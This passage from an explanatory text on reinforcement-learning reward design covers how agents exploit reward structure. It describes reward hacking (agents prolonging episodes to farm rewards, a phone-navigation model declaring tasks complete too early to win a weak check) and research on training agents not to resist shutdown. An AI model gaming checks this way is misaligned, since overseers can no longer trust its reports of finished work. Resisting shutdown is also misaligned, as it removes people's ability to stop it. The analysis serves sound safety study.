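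To reward each event only once, the program has to record which events it has already rewarded, and the agent should be able to observe that record. Otherwise the same target sometimes gives a reward and sometimes doesn't, which makes learning harder in the same way as an invisible time limit. The designer also has to define what counts as the same event. If each new file counts as a separate event, for example, an agent could keep earning points by creating files.

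A cap on the total reward from the loop is easier to program. If the loop stops giving reward after 10 points, the best plan is to loop for ten steps and then finish, for a return of 54.8. In theory, any cap eventually leads to completion, because the agent has no reason to stay once it reaches the cap. But a high cap still causes a long delay and gives the agent less practice at finishing.

Qin and colleagues used a cap to train language models to write and run code while solving problems. A run earns 1 for a correct final result and −1 otherwise, a small reward for correct formatting, and a reward for the number *n* of valid tool calls:

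$$R_{\text{tool}} = \min(1,\; 0.1\,n).$$

Leaving formatting aside, a wrong answer with ten calls scores 0 and a correct answer with no calls scores 1, so no number of calls can make up for a wrong answer. But the model still has a reason to make ten calls on every problem, even an easy one, because they raise the score for a correct answer from 1 to 2.

Without a reward for tool calls, Qwen2.5-32B got so many error messages that it stopped using code and reasoned in plain text. With the reward, it learned to use the tool but then made so many calls that it ran out of space before submitting an answer, and accuracy fell. It is unclear whether that run capped the tool-call reward. If it did, the model was not maximizing its reward, because calls after the tenth earned nothing and risked losing the 2 points that separate success from failure.

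To fix this, they phased the reward out, multiplying it by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps, so that the model learns early to use the tool and later earns reward almost only for results. Adding this temporary reward to the rest of their method raised the 32B model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 56.9 to 60.1 percent, but it lowered a 7B model's success rate on one set of household tasks from 90.6 to 85.2 percent.

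Agents can also keep a habit after the reward that taught it stops. Models trained this way to answer questions with a search engine made about 14 calls per question, although the cap meant that calls after the tenth added no reward. Qin and colleagues attribute the high number to the early encouragement, but they also found that repeated searching helped with questions that needed several facts. The high number may therefore reflect a leftover habit, a sensible way to search, or both.

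### Agents that declare completion too soon

If the designer removes every reward along the way, an agent has nothing to preserve, but it may try to collect the final reward without doing the work. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that learned to navigate simulated phone screens. The model sees a screen and either clicks an icon or declares the task complete. The reward depended mainly on the final turn, and a successful run normally had to end with a declaration. Early in training, the model learned to declare completion too soon and too often, so its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose rapidly.

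This explanation is incomplete, because the main text describes a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise, so falsely declaring completion would earn nothing. The final turn must have earned reward in some other way. It may have been scored like the turns in single-turn training, where a separate rule automatically gives a declaration full marks for position accuracy because it involves no click. If so, declaring completion would have been the easiest way to do well.

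The remedy was to train the model mostly on clicks. Output length then stayed stable and reward rose gradually. But a model that rarely declares completion in training gets little practice at deciding when to stop, so something outside the model has to detect when the task is complete.

In a later test on screenshots from real software, the trained agent correctly declared completion in 221 of the 230 cases where the task was finished. An agent that always declared completion would have scored 230, so this result doesn't show that premature declarations are rare. In the 971 cases where a click was needed, the agent chose the right click 64 percent of the time, so at most 36 percent of its responses in those cases could have been premature declarations.

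The looping agent and this one need opposite corrections. Rewarding intermediate steps gives an agent a reason to prolong the episode, while rewarding only the last turn gives it a reason to end the episode early if the check is weak. Step penalties that fix the first problem can therefore make the second one worse, as in the table above, so a designer should improve the check before penalizing steps more heavily.

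### Training for indifference to episode length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and co-authors try to train agents that do their task well but have no preference about how long the episode lasts, so that they never resist being shut down.

Their scheme groups episodes into series. In each episode, the program divides the agent's score by the best possible score for an episode of that length. It then multiplies the result by λ^*n*, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and *n* is how many earlier episodes in the series had the same length. (The full formula also contains a scaling factor, which depends only on the episode's place in the series and the number of possible lengths.)

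Suppose the looping agent can either finish at once, scoring 50, or finish on the 50th step, scoring 69.4. Dividing each score by the best score for that length makes both worth 1, so the agent gains nothing from the extra 19.4. With λ = 0.9 and a series of two episodes, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. An agent that tosses a coin each time earns 1.95 on average, because half the time its second choice differs from its first. An agent that remembered its first choice could alternate and earn 2, so the scheme only teaches random choice if the agent can't tell what it did earlier in the series.

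Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed the end of the episode. Agents trained with the researchers' scheme learned to choose almost at random between the available episode lengths and to collect coins effectively at each length. Agents trained on an ordinary reward consistently chose the length that let them collect more.

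An indifferent agent won't reliably finish a task promptly. The agent in the example would still spend 49 steps in the loop half the time. But it has less reason to interfere when someone else ends the episode, so a person or another program could stop the loop. The scheme requires the designer to know the best possible score for every episode length. That is easy to calculate for a small grid with a few coins, but nobody knows it for a day's work on a large codebase.
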